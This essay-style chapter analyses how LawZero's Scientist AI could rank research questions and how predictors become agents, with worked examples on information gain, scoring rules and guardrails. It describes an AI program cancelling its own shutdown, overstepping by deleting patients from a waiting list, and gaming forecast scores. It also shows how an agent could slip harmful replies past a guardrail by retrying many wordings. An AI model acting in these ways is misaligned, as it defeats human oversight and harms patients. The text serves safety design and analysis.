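The Predictor cannot give a probability for "The toxicity of compound D is the most important question in lung medicine." Like "Red is the best color", the statement is neither true nor false until somebody adds a criterion. The table gives three criteria that would make the statement true or false.

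| Version of the question | A statement the Predictor could evaluate | What somebody has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would most reduce uncertainty? | "This experiment will cut the uncertainty about the cause of the disease by at least 0.3 bits" | The uncertainty that counts |
| Which answer would most improve a stated outcome? | "If the hospital finds out whether D is toxic before deciding, fewer than 50 of its lung patients will die next year" | The outcome, and what each result is worth |
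| Which question would experts call most important? | "Most members of this lung society would rank D's toxicity first among these ten questions" | The experts and the wording of the survey |

Each choice in the last column serves somebody's purpose. Reducing uncertainty serves whoever wants to understand the subject, usually the scientists who defined it. Improving an outcome serves whoever chose that outcome, who could be the hospital, its patients or a drug company. A survey reflects the priorities of the experts and of whoever decided who counts as an expert.

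In all three versions, "answer" means the result of a study. The Predictor's own reply, such as a probability of 0.1 that D is toxic, is only the starting point for working out whether the study is worth doing.

### Expected information gain

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a statement with probability p is

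H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, as for a fair coin toss, 0.47 bits at 0.1, and zero when the probability is 0 or 1. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(e) = H(θ) − the sum over results o of P(o | e) × H(θ | o, e)

Here θ is the unknown the experiment is about. Suppose a laboratory assigns a probability of 0.5 to the theory that protein P drives the scarring in a lung disease. It can block P in a tissue sample and see whether the scarring slows, which has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the scarring slows, the probability of the theory rises to 0.82, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.11. The experiment reduces the entropy from 1 bit to an average of 0.60 bits, so its expected gain is 0.40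 bits.

The formula for information gain contains no payoffs, so it treats all uncertainty alike. Finding out which of 1,024 raffle tickets will win yields 10 bits, while finding out whether a vaccine is safe yields at most 1 bit. The number of bits also depends on how someone divides up the unknown, since "Which virus causes this disease?" can yield many more than "Does a virus cause this disease?". So although the formula looks neutral, anyone who uses it to set priorities has already decided which unknowns should count.

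### Value of information

Ronald Howard, an American engineer who helped found the field of decision analysis, published a different measure in 1966. It is the expected improvement in a decision from having the answer first:

VOI = the sum over answers o of P(o) × max_a E[U(a) | o] − max_a E[U(a)]

U(a) is how much the person deciding values the result of action a, E is the average given what she knows, and max_a means she takes the action with the highest average. In the first term she decides after hearing the answer, and in the second she decides without it. If no possible answer would change her decision, the value is zero, however uncertain she is.

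This can make a striking experiment look ordinary. In the earlier example, a perfect test of whether protein P drives the scarring would move the probability that compound D works from 0.27 to either 0.46 or 0.08, with equal chances. A trial of D costs $100,000 and a working drug is worth $1 million to the hospital, so without the test the hospital would run the trial, for an expected profit of $170,000. If it tested P first, half the time it would run the trial with an expected profit of $360,000, and half the time it would skip the trial and make $0. That averages $180,000, so the test is worth only $10,000.

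If the trial had cost $270,000, the hospital would have had no reason to prefer running it to skipping it, and the same test would have been worth $95,000. In both cases, the test would yield exactly one bit of information about protein P.

### Two questions ranked both ways

Suppose a hospital can study only one of two questions, and that a study would answer either one perfectly. Question A is whether a new staff rota would shorten patients' stays. The probability that it would is 0.5, and adopting the rota is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. Question B is whether a promising compound is toxic. The probability that it is toxic is 0.1, and using it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is toxic. In each case the hospital can also do nothing, which is worth 0.

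| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected value of the best choice without the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value with the answer | 0.5 | 9 |
| Value of information | 0.5 | 9 |

A ranks first by information gain, but B ranks far higher by value of information. Without an answer to B, using the compound would have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the hospital would not use it. With an answer, it could use the compound in the 90% of cases where it is safe, for an expected value of 9.

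Now suppose the rota is worth +10 or −10, and the loss from a toxic compound is only 20. The hospital would then use the compound without asking, for an expected value of 7, and the answer to B would add only 2. The answer to A would add 5, so A is again the more valuable question. The probabilities and the information gains are the same as before.

Even a perfect Predictor therefore could not rank A and B by value without being told the stakes, and people may disagree about those. A manufacturer might expect to pay 20 in damages for a toxic drug, while a patients' group counts the full loss of 100. With 10 at stake on the rota, the manufacturer would study the rota first and the patients' group would study the compound first, even if they agreed on every probability.

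For a compound that is safe with probability 0.9, the value of B is the smaller of 9 and one tenth of the loss from toxicity. Raising the loss from 20 to 40 doubles this value, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does not change it, because at 100 the hospital already refuses to use the compound untested.

Real studies are less decisive. Suppose the toxicity test detects 80% of toxic compounds and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Under the original stakes, the hospital would use the compound only after a clean result, so B would be worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1 instead of 9, before subtracting the cost of the test.

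#### Questions that are worthless alone

Ranking the questions in a research agenda one at a time can miss their value in combination. For example, a drug might be worth +1 to patients whose two genetic markers match and −1 to everyone else, where each marker is equally likely to take either of two forms. Learning one marker leaves the chance of a match at 0.5, so it gives no information about whether the drug will work and has no value for deciding whether to use it. Learning both shows whether the drug will work and is worth 0.5.

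A program that ranked questions individually would put both markers at the bottom of the list and might never reach them. It could rank pairs instead, but forty questions make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Much basic research is like the first marker, in that its results are useful only when combined with others that nobody has yet thought to look for. A value-of-information calculation can include only the decisions that somebody has described.

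### Asking what experts would choose

A user who doesn't want to set payoffs can leave the choice to experts. "Most members of this professional society would rank question B first" is a factual statement about people, and the Predictor could estimate its probability from papers, grant applications and past surveys. If the society has only a few hundred members, surveying them directly might be simpler.

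A forecast of how experts would rank research questions can be mistaken for a measure of how important those questions are. Experts can be wrong about what is important, just as they can be wrong about what is true. In 1975, ulcer specialists would probably have ranked stress and acid highest, and an accurate forecast of that ranking would have directed money away from research on bacteria. Patients might have chosen differently, perhaps preferring a study of how to get through a working day in pain. The Predictor can forecast either group's ranking, but somebody has to decide which group to ask about.

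Publishing the forecast might also influence the experts, which would make it one of the self-fulfilling forecasts discussed above.

### The criterion in LawZero's plans

In their 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system forms competing theories from existing data and proposes experiments that would help tell them apart. People run the experiments, and the results are added to the data for the next round. A good experiment is one with high expected information gain about the theories.

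There are far too many possible experiments to score them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a separate experiment generator with GFlowNets, a method Bengio helped to develop, in which a network learns to propose items more often the better they score. Calculating the score is also expensive, because it means averaging over theories and results. They would train another network to estimate it from simulated examples, each made in three steps:

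1. Draw a candidate experiment from the current generator.
2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment, according to the theories' probabilities.
3. Draw a result, assuming that the theory is correct and somebody runs the experiment.

The network then learns from the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the result under that theory, divided by the result's average probability over all the theories. In the tissue example, suppose the system draws the theory that P drives the scarring, then draws the result that the scarring slows. This result has a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.55 on average, so the draw contributes log₂(0.9/0.55) = 0.71. If the system draws the same theory but the scarring doesn't slow, the draw contributes log₂(0.1/0.45) = −2.17. Over many draws of theories and results, the average is 0.40 bits, which is the information gain calculated earlier.

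Bengio and colleagues would have the Guardrail screen out dangerous or unethical experiments. They also want to prevent the system from proposing to tamper with its sources of information, for example by altering an instrument so that its readings look more decisive. They suggest excluding such tampering from the candidate experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

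None of this determines which subject deserves study. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will help with humanity's most pressing problems, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but the score does not distinguish a theory about malaria from one about the rings of Saturn. Somebody has to make that choice earlier, when selecting the theories. In practice the selection may be simple, since Bengio and colleagues expect that systems specialised in one scientific field would be enough for much research. For example, a hospital that buys a system for lung medicine has already settled a large part of its research agenda.

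They also have their own agenda and would like Scientist AI to help answer whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They chose these questions based on outcomes rather than a calculation of information gain, since they think such an agent may be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one.

In its press release for the formal paper, LawZero promises help with generating hypotheses but gives no criterion for choosing between questions. Information gain therefore remains the only criterion that LawZero's researchers have worked out in any detail. It suits a laboratory that has already chosen its problem, but it would be a poor guide for a ministry dividing money between malaria and astronomy. The ministry would need to state what it wants to achieve.

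### What the list leaves out

Information gain, value of information and expert opinion can only rank the candidates they are given. A missing theory can also make a good experiment on the list look worthless.

Suppose doctors at a hospital in 1975 give stress and acid a probability of 0.475 each as the main cause of ulcers, and infection 0.05. They are considering two experiments. In a trial of stress relief, patients are 80% likely to improve if stress is the cause and 20% likely otherwise. A culture of stomach tissue is 90% likely to grow bacteria if infection is the cause and 5% likely otherwise, because of contamination. These numbers are invented. The table also shows what happens if nobody thinks of infection and the other two causes get 0.5 each.

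| Experiment | Gain with infection on the list | Gain with infection missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of stress relief | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Culture of stomach tissue | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |

Without the infection theory, the culture appears useless, because the stress and acid theories both predict a 5% chance of bacteria. The calculation is correct for the theories it was given, but a user who looked only at the scores couldn't tell that a theory was missing.

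Even with infection on the list, the culture ranks second, so a generator that always chose the top experiment would not propose it. The plan to draw experiments at random, favouring the informative ones, has an advantage here. If the generator drew these two in proportion to their information gains, it would propose the culture about 35% of the time. Ranking by value of information might even put the culture first, since a course of antibiotics could replace years of treatment for excess acid.

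The experiment generator learns from experiments it has sampled itself, with some added exploration. If it never samples a certain kind of experiment, that kind is never scored, and nobody finds out how informative it might have been. People can add their own candidates for the system to score, but this helps only if they do it before the ranking influences what they consider. Whoever or whatever generates the candidates can therefore keep an experiment off the agenda without anyone deciding to reject it.

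### Why accuracy is a bad reward for advice

It would be a mistake to judge advice about which questions to ask by whether the adviser's forecasts come true. Suppose LawZero rewarded a system for its accuracy on whichever question it recommended. With honest forecasts, the expected Brier score for a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), and lower is better. Question A, with a probability of 0.5, would score 0.25, and question B, with a probability of 0.1, would score 0.09. A question with a probability of 0.01 would score about 0.01, so the system would do best by recommending studies whose results are almost certain beforehand. For yes-or-no questions with perfect answers, ranking by expected score is exactly the reverse of ranking by information gain.

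In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The client follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the forecast and the result. They show that the payment can safely reward accuracy only about the outcome's expected benefit to the client. Rewarding accuracy about anything else encourages the expert to recommend actions whose outcomes are easy to predict.

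The problem remains if the expert makes no recommendation and only gives a forecast for each option. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson calls this a fundamental conflict of interest. Suppose a funder will back whichever of two projects has the better forecast, and the true chances of success are 0.6 for project X and 0.1 for project Y. An honest forecaster gets X funded and expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If she instead gives X a chance of 0.05, the funder backs Y, and her honest forecast for Y has an expected score of 0.09. Her false forecast for X is never scored, because nobody finds out how X would have done.

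Changing the scoring formula does not solve this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the preprint of Hudson's paper, cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They showed that if the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can reliably make honesty the best strategy.

#### Randomness and competition

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding honest advice, lists several ways round the problem. In one, the client chooses at random, with every option having some chance of being picked. The funder could back the better-looking project 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice she made. Both forecasts would then count equally on average. Honest forecasts for X and Y would have an expected total score of 0.33, while forecasting a chance of 0.05 for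 X would raise it to about 0.63 (lower scores are better). The drawback is that one time in a hundred the funder backs a project she believes to be inferior, and the forecaster's score for that project is multiplied by 100.

Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete. Each forecasts every project and receives her own score minus the other's. An easy project improves both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the funder towards it. The funder considers only the more favourable forecast for each project. If one forecaster understates X, the other can forecast it honestly, so that X gets the money and the first forecaster gets the lower score. Hudson proves that, with at least two forecasters, the funder at equilibrium chooses the option she would have preferred had she known the truth. Equilibrium here means that no forecaster can gain by changing her forecasts while the others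 keep theirs.

A client could also reward the adviser according to how well things turn out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* shows that giving good recommendations can then be the adviser's best policy, provided that following the advice doesn't determine which results anyone can observe. This would defeat LawZero's purpose, though, because a Predictor trained this way would have a stake in the outcome.

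#### What Scientist AI does instead

Consequence-invariance rules out rewarding the system for realised accuracy or for good outcomes. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Training aims at the posterior even for projects that nobody will fund, so the Predictor would gain nothing by understating X. Program code then calculates a recommendation from the Predictor's probabilities and from payoffs that somebody has supplied.

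This removes the incentive to mislead, but it also removes the usual way of learning whether advice was any good. The incentive could return through LawZero's customers. If hospitals preferred the version of the system with the best record on the questions it recommended, and LawZero kept that version because it sold well, the system would be selected by the results of its recommendations, which the training rules forbid. To avoid this, LawZero would have to ignore popularity when choosing between versions. That would be unusual for a supplier, though perhaps easier for a nonprofit.

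### Results that return as training data

The rule against learning from consequences applies only within a single training run. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the effects of the Predictor's own answers, to enter the next run's larger dataset as ordinary records. Otherwise, Scientist AI could never learn from the experiments it proposed. They point out that a Predictor gains nothing in its current run by manipulating data that people will collect later.

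Its recommendations will still influence those data, even if it has no goal of doing so. Suppose a Predictor initially gives each compound in a certain family a 1/5 probability of working, and lowers this to 1/(5 + n) after n failures and no successes. The hospital keeps testing as long as the probability is at least 0.1. After six failures the probability is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the hospital stops.

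If one in five compounds in the family really works, there is a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance that the first six tests all fail and the hospital abandons a good family. Every later dataset would contain the same six failures, so every later Predictor would give the same 0.09. An audit would find nothing wrong with the Predictor, because its estimate would be correct given the data and would not be influenced by any goal, hidden or otherwise.

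The formal paper records which observations people selected as well as what they saw. A Predictor that models how the hospital chooses its tests should therefore not treat missing results as a sign of further failures. But it cannot supply the results of tests that nobody ran. Bengio and colleagues assume that a growing dataset will eventually reveal everything that observation can reveal about how the world works. They count a statement as directly observable only if there is some chance that somebody will record it, so the assumption could hold even if nobody ever tested the abandoned family again.

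#### Shifts that a system causes itself

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. Such shifts can be desirable. A good collision alarm reduces collisions, and a research tool that proposes good experiments is supposed to change what scientists know.

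A shift can also make a system look better than it is. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news service that predicts what its readers will click on. It can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The same could happen to Scientist AI. Suppose 80% of its queries are about cancer, with an average Brier score of 0.10, and 20% are about tropical diseases, with an average of 0.20. The overall average is 0.12. If the researchers studying tropical diseases stop using the system, the average improves to 0.10, even though no forecast has improved. The next training set would probably also contain fewer results on tropical diseases.

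Whether a system learns to exploit such shifts depends on how its developers train it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists, because some behaviour would improve the score, and one that training reveals to the system. Their small test has two random quantities, both averaging zero, so the best honest forecast for each is 0. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. If both have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have a total squared error of 2 per step on average. Forecasting just above 0.5 every time raises the error on one quantity to about 1.25 but removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

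Ordinary training passed the test, because each update depended only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They still measured performance by forecasting error, but this method could lead to high rates of manipulation, because copies that happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better and spread. In a simulated news service, the same method produced earlier and larger changes in users' interests.

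LawZero's rules forbid this kind of selection within a training run, but it could still happen between runs. Suppose LawZero tested two designs at two hospitals, retrained each on its own hospital's results, and kept the one that then fitted its hospital's data better. That design might be the one that had steered its hospital towards predictable research. Each run would have used a fixed dataset, as the formal paper requires, but the sequence of runs would resemble population-based training with a population of two. To avoid this, LawZero would have to apply its rule to the whole sequence and, at a minimum, compare the designs on the same data.

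Krueger and colleagues tried a related remedy, moving the systems between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. The experiments are small and date from 2020, and none involved a system trained to match a posterior. But they show that a harmless-looking change to how developers select a system can alter its behaviour, even when the measure of success stays the same.

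Better selection between designs would not help with the abandoned compounds, because the Predictor made no error there. The hospital needs more data, which it can get by reserving part of its budget for testing low-ranked candidates. On the current estimate, the first such test has an expected loss of about $9,000. But if one in five compounds in the family actually works, five more tests have a 67% chance of including at least one success, and a single success would raise the estimate back above 0.1.

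## When a program asks the questions

If a hospital routinely runs whichever experiment the system ranks first, the person who reads the ranking and orders the experiment adds little except delay. The hospital could replace her with a short program, and could automate any other work in which the next step follows from the last answer.

### From answers to actions

Suppose the hospital wants fewer than 50 patients to be waiting for a lung scan on 1 June. Call this statement G. A program could pursue it as follows:

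1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the Predictor for the probability of G given do(action).
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened and add the record to the context.
5. Return to step 1, and stop on 1 June.

In the first round, the Predictor might give probabilities of 0.20 for sending patients reminders, 0.60 for opening evening appointments and 0.35 for using a partner clinic (all numbers here are invented). The program opens evening appointments. A week later, half of them are empty because too few staff volunteered. Once this result is added to the context, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and the program starts sending patients to the partner clinic.

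An observer would say that the system is trying to shorten the list, because it switches to another method when the first one fails. Yet the Predictor only returns probabilities, and it would return the same ones to a journalist writing about waiting lists. The goal is in the program, in statement G and the word "highest". If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the system would always choose the action least likely to shorten the list, and the Predictor's answers would be just as honest. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because step 4 supplies the memory.

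Up to step 2, the program is what Holden Karnofsky called a tool. Step 3 makes it an agent.

Honest answers can even lead such a program to protect itself. Suppose one available action is to cancel its own nightly shutdown. A program that runs all night can fill cancelled appointments immediately, so the Predictor might correctly give this action 0.70. The program would then cancel its shutdown, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on and the Predictor has no goals.

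### Letting the program write the questions

As long as the hospital's staff write the list of actions, the program can do only what they have thought of. A trained model could write a longer list, which might include an action no member of staff would have proposed, such as "Remove every patient who has not confirmed by Friday". The Predictor would correctly give this action 0.95, because it would make G true.

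The program could also ask questions that aren't about actions. It might ask whether missed appointments are the main reason for the long list, get a probability of 0.8, and then ask how to reduce them. It could choose between such questions by their value of information, using G to set the payoffs. Reducing missed appointments would then temporarily become a goal in its own right, though no one at the hospital had chosen it.

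| Arrangement | Who or what writes the questions | Who or what picks the action | What the hospital's staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ask | Staff | Staff | Every question and every action |
| Program advises | Program | Staff | The goal, and whether to accept each proposal |
| Program acts from a fixed list | Program, about the listed actions | Program | The goal, the list and when to stop |
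| Program writes its own list and questions | Program | Program | The goal, the forbidden harms, the limits on money and access, and when to stop |

In the last arrangement, the staff make almost all their decisions before the program asks its first question. They could still read its log and intervene, but nobody will read the full log of a program that asks 10,000 questions a day.

### LawZero's plans for agents

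Bengio and colleagues concede in their formal paper that a whole system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not. They mention a Scaffold that consults both an untrusted agent and a Guardrail. Their proof does not cover such systems, and they list safety cases for them as future work.

An appendix to the paper addresses the objection that a competitive AI has to be active, because it must run experiments, look things up and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that the part that acts can be separate from the part that must stay honest. People or readable code can act, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. The system's goals are then written down where an auditor can find them.

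They also set conditions for using tools such as databases and simulations. The system may use a tool only to make its answer to the current query more accurate, and the tool's output may enter the Predictor only as context. If a trained component chooses which tool to use, its training must reward it for reducing the Predictor's error and never for effects in the outside world. A search for trial results on compound D would meet these conditions. Opening evening appointments would not, because its purpose is to change the hospital rather than to answer a question. The waiting-list program is therefore the kind of agent that the paper leaves to be designed later.

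In the 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting agents by restricting their knowledge to one field, reducing the range of things they can do, letting them plan only a short way ahead, and having a trustworthy AI check their actions. The hospital could apply the third suggestion by having its program ask about next week's list instead of the one on 1 June. Cancelling the nightly shutdown would then look less useful, because most of its benefit comes later. But so would training another technician, which may be what the hospital needs most.

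#### What an auditor can read

A goal written in readable code is easier to inspect and change than one hidden in a neural network. An auditor who reads the five steps above can see what the program pursues, and the hospital can change it in a minute. But the auditor can't predict from those steps what the program will do. Similarly, the rules a chess program uses to pick its moves may fit on a few pages, but nobody can work out from them how it will play its next game.

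The advantage shrinks further if an untrusted agent proposes the actions, an arrangement Bengio and colleagues mention. Someone reading the code would see only that the system requests a proposal from the agent and then queries the Guardrail about whether to allow it. Whatever goals the agent acquired in training would remain in its network, and safety would depend on the Guardrail's veto.

The veto is also harder to design for actions than for answers. Withholding an answer is usually safe, but a program that adjusts a patient's ventilator cannot safely do nothing. The formal paper says that an agent needs a conservative default action for when the Guardrail rejects its proposal. For the ventilator, this might be to hold the last safe setting and call a nurse. Somebody has to choose such a default for every situation the agent might face, including the middle of a task.

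### A cautious estimate of harm

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) offer a more cautious way to decide on a veto. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm may hide a correct warning from one of them, so they look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

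Suppose an agent proposes an action, the hospital allows a risk of up to 0.10, and there are four theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.086, which is the average risk, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the action.

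The paper's first rule picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Here that is theory D, so the estimate is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the action. After enough data, this estimate is never lower than the chance of harm under the true theory. This is because the true theory then has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

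This result requires that the true theory be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that the observations be independent draws from a source that doesn't change. An agent breaks the second condition as soon as its actions affect what it observes next. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The second rule drops the requirement of independence. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among those it kept. With k = 0.1, the rule keeps A, B and C but drops D, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. The estimate is 0.30, and the guardrail still blocks the action. If

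k < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low at any point, however long the agent runs.

But nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, and for a theory of anything complicated it will be tiny. If it were one in a million and the hospital wanted 95% confidence, k would have to be below 0.00000005. The rule would then keep D and probably many far-fetched theories, and at least one of them would predict disaster from almost any action.

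Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions to earn rewards, for up to 25 steps, without knowing the rule that set the rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion killed the agent and ended the game, which stood in for a conflict between profit and safety. With k close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when k was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected very little. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The guarantee therefore brought no clear practical benefit at settings that let the agent earn more than a little.

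The cautious rule may help more with tampering. Suppose the waiting-list program could delete patients' complaints. Harm means that patients suffer under one theory, and that the hospital records a complaint under another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot settle which is right. If k is small enough, the rule very probably keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt to delete complaints because deleting them is harmful under one of the two.

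#### When the agent looks for gaps

The 2024 paper ends with a list of unsolved problems. One is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the system that estimates the risk. This problem weakens the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

The figure of 10^−20,000 for the mental-health chatbot, with an independent 1% chance of error on each reply, holds only if the chatbot submits just one version of each of its 10,000 harmful replies. If it could submit up to 2,000 equally harmful versions of each reply, it would have a 99.998% chance of getting all 10,000 approved, because it could keep trying versions until the Predictor wrongly approved one.

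The Scaffold could limit the number of attempts. With at most ten versions of each reply, the probability falls back to about 10^−10,195. This safeguard belongs in readable code. The limit would not stop an agent that learned over many conversations which kinds of wording pass, and the formal paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

### Why users will build such loops

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will turn question-answering systems into agents because agents are more useful. Gwern points out that people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about the route.

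Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose an agent needs 2 seconds for each of 100 actions, and a person needs 60 seconds to approve each one. The job takes about 103 minutes. An infinitely fast agent would shorten it by only 3 minutes, while removing the person would shorten it by 100. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay and may contribute less. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. The human players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

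Two other sources describe further pressure to turn AI tools into agents. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, says that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. If a hospital asks for the best way to shorten its waiting list, the AI may therefore recommend that it run the bookings itself. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

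By 2026, this part of the prediction had largely come true. In his September post, Bengio says companies routinely train their most advanced models to use software tools and deal with people. Gwern also cites an opposing view from Eric Drexler, who argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow tools would win in the market anyway. That now looks wrong about the leading companies, though narrow tools may still do well in fields such as drug discovery.

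#### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be better even at answering questions. A system that chooses what to pay attention to, how long to compute and which data to collect will learn more than one that takes whatever data it is given. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human Go games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

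The evidence from current models is mixed. According to Bengio's post, they get most of their data about the world in the first stage of training, when they learn to imitate text. That supports the reply that most of a model's ability comes from prediction, and less from the agent built on top of it. But companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason before they answer, which helps them get more answers right and supports Gwern's position.

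Much of the disagreement comes from the word "action". Gwern counts choosing which part of an image to examine as an action, but a system can do this without preferring one state of the world to another. The Explainer makes the same kind of choice when it proposes intermediate statements, and LawZero's rules allow training to reward it for improving accuracy on fixed data. So LawZero could get many of the benefits on Gwern's list without giving the Predictor a goal.

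The exception is collecting new data from the world. AlphaGo could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can simulate a patient that well, so somebody has to run the trials. Under LawZero's rules, the results can't be used to train the Predictor until the next training run. A competitor that learned continuously from its own experiments might improve faster.

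LawZero's best answer to the argument from usefulness is therefore to accept that people will build loops and offer a safer way to build them. If the Guardrail took 2 seconds to check each action, the job of 100 actions would take under 7 minutes, which is twice as long as with no check but far quicker than with a person approving every step. Some users would still switch the Guardrail off to save about 3 minutes.

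### Supplied goals and acquired goals

The waiting-list program has a goal that somebody typed in. The agents in Bengio's September post pursued goals that nobody had specified, and he suggests they acquired them in training. LawZero's design addresses acquired goals, so a supplied goal can be dangerous even if the design works perfectly.

A supplied goal can go wrong through its wording, as in the example of removing unconfirmed patients from the list. The 2025 plan calls this goal misspecification. An acquired goal can go wrong even if the wording is perfect, because the system may have learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training, which the plan calls goal misgeneralization. For instance, an agent trained on staff approval might have learned to keep the staff happy, and it would continue to do so after the hospital gave it a different goal. In the five-step program,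 by contrast, replacing G removes the old goal completely.

Supplied goals are also easier to investigate. Before starting the program, the hospital could ask the Predictor how likely the program is to remove patients from the list without treating them. A Predictor with no goal of its own has no reason to hide the answer, whereas a system with its own goal might. This may be the strongest argument for building agents on an honest Predictor, although the check works only if the hospital thinks to ask.

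Instrumental goals are a danger with both kinds. The program that cancelled its own shutdown did so to pursue a goal the hospital had given it. Removing hidden goals from the Predictor doesn't solve this problem, so the Guardrail would have to catch it.

The Guardrail can't protect against an operator who doesn't want it. The 2025 plan warns that some people may deliberately release dangerous agents, for profit or out of malice. An operator with a copy of the Predictor could delete the Guardrail's veto as easily as a programmer could change "highest" to "lowest". LawZero could prevent this by keeping the Predictor on its own computers and letting others use it only through an approved Scaffold. LawZero would then have to decide which goals people may pursue with the Predictor.

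## Whether people who ask the questions still set the agenda

If LawZero had to decide which goals people may pursue with the Predictor, it would gain some control over its users' research. People can therefore lose some control of their research agenda even if the Predictor has no goals of its own.

### A hidden agenda, drift and transfer

Agenda control is the power to set a research agenda and decide which options anyone considers. Suppose a hospital has used Scientist AI for ten years, and most of its lung research is now about genetics, although its doctors used to care more about air pollution.

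One possible explanation is that the system acquired a hidden goal that genetics research happened to serve, and slanted its answers to promote that research.

Another is drift. Each year the staff ran whichever study the system ranked first. The genetics studies produced data that led to further genetics studies. No single answer had much effect, but together they gave the hospital a research agenda that neither its staff nor anyone else had chosen.

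The remaining explanation is that control of the agenda has passed to other people. A company that sells gene sequencers may have supplied most of the training records, or the designers may have chosen a ranking criterion that favours questions with clear genetic answers.

LawZero's design is meant to prevent only the hidden agenda, and the safety bound that Bengio and colleagues prove does not cover drift or transfer. A hidden agenda would require answers that depart from the posterior, but drift and transfer could both happen even if every answer matched the posterior exactly.

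### The case for leaving the questions to people

A user can ignore an answer, as a driver can ignore a route on Google Maps. She can ask again with different assumptions, and her earlier questions won't affect the new answer. She can also ask a different system or a colleague. If the system has no goals, it won't try to flatter her or wear her down until she agrees, which is an advantage over an adviser who wants something.

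But she won't do any of this unless she has some reason to doubt the answer. Comparing systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three systems has a 20% chance of omitting the most important hypothesis from its list. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all three omit it is 0.8%. If they omit it because they all learned from the same literature, which barely mentions it, the chance is still 20%.

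### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model of how people with the right to decide can lose control to people with better information. They called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

In their model, a principal chooses among projects that look alike to anyone uninformed. Some would be disastrous, so picking one at random is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability E, and her adviser independently learns this with probability e. Suppose a hospital director is informed 10% of the time and her adviser 90%.

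| Who is informed | Probability | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The director, with or without the adviser | 0.10 | Her own judgement |
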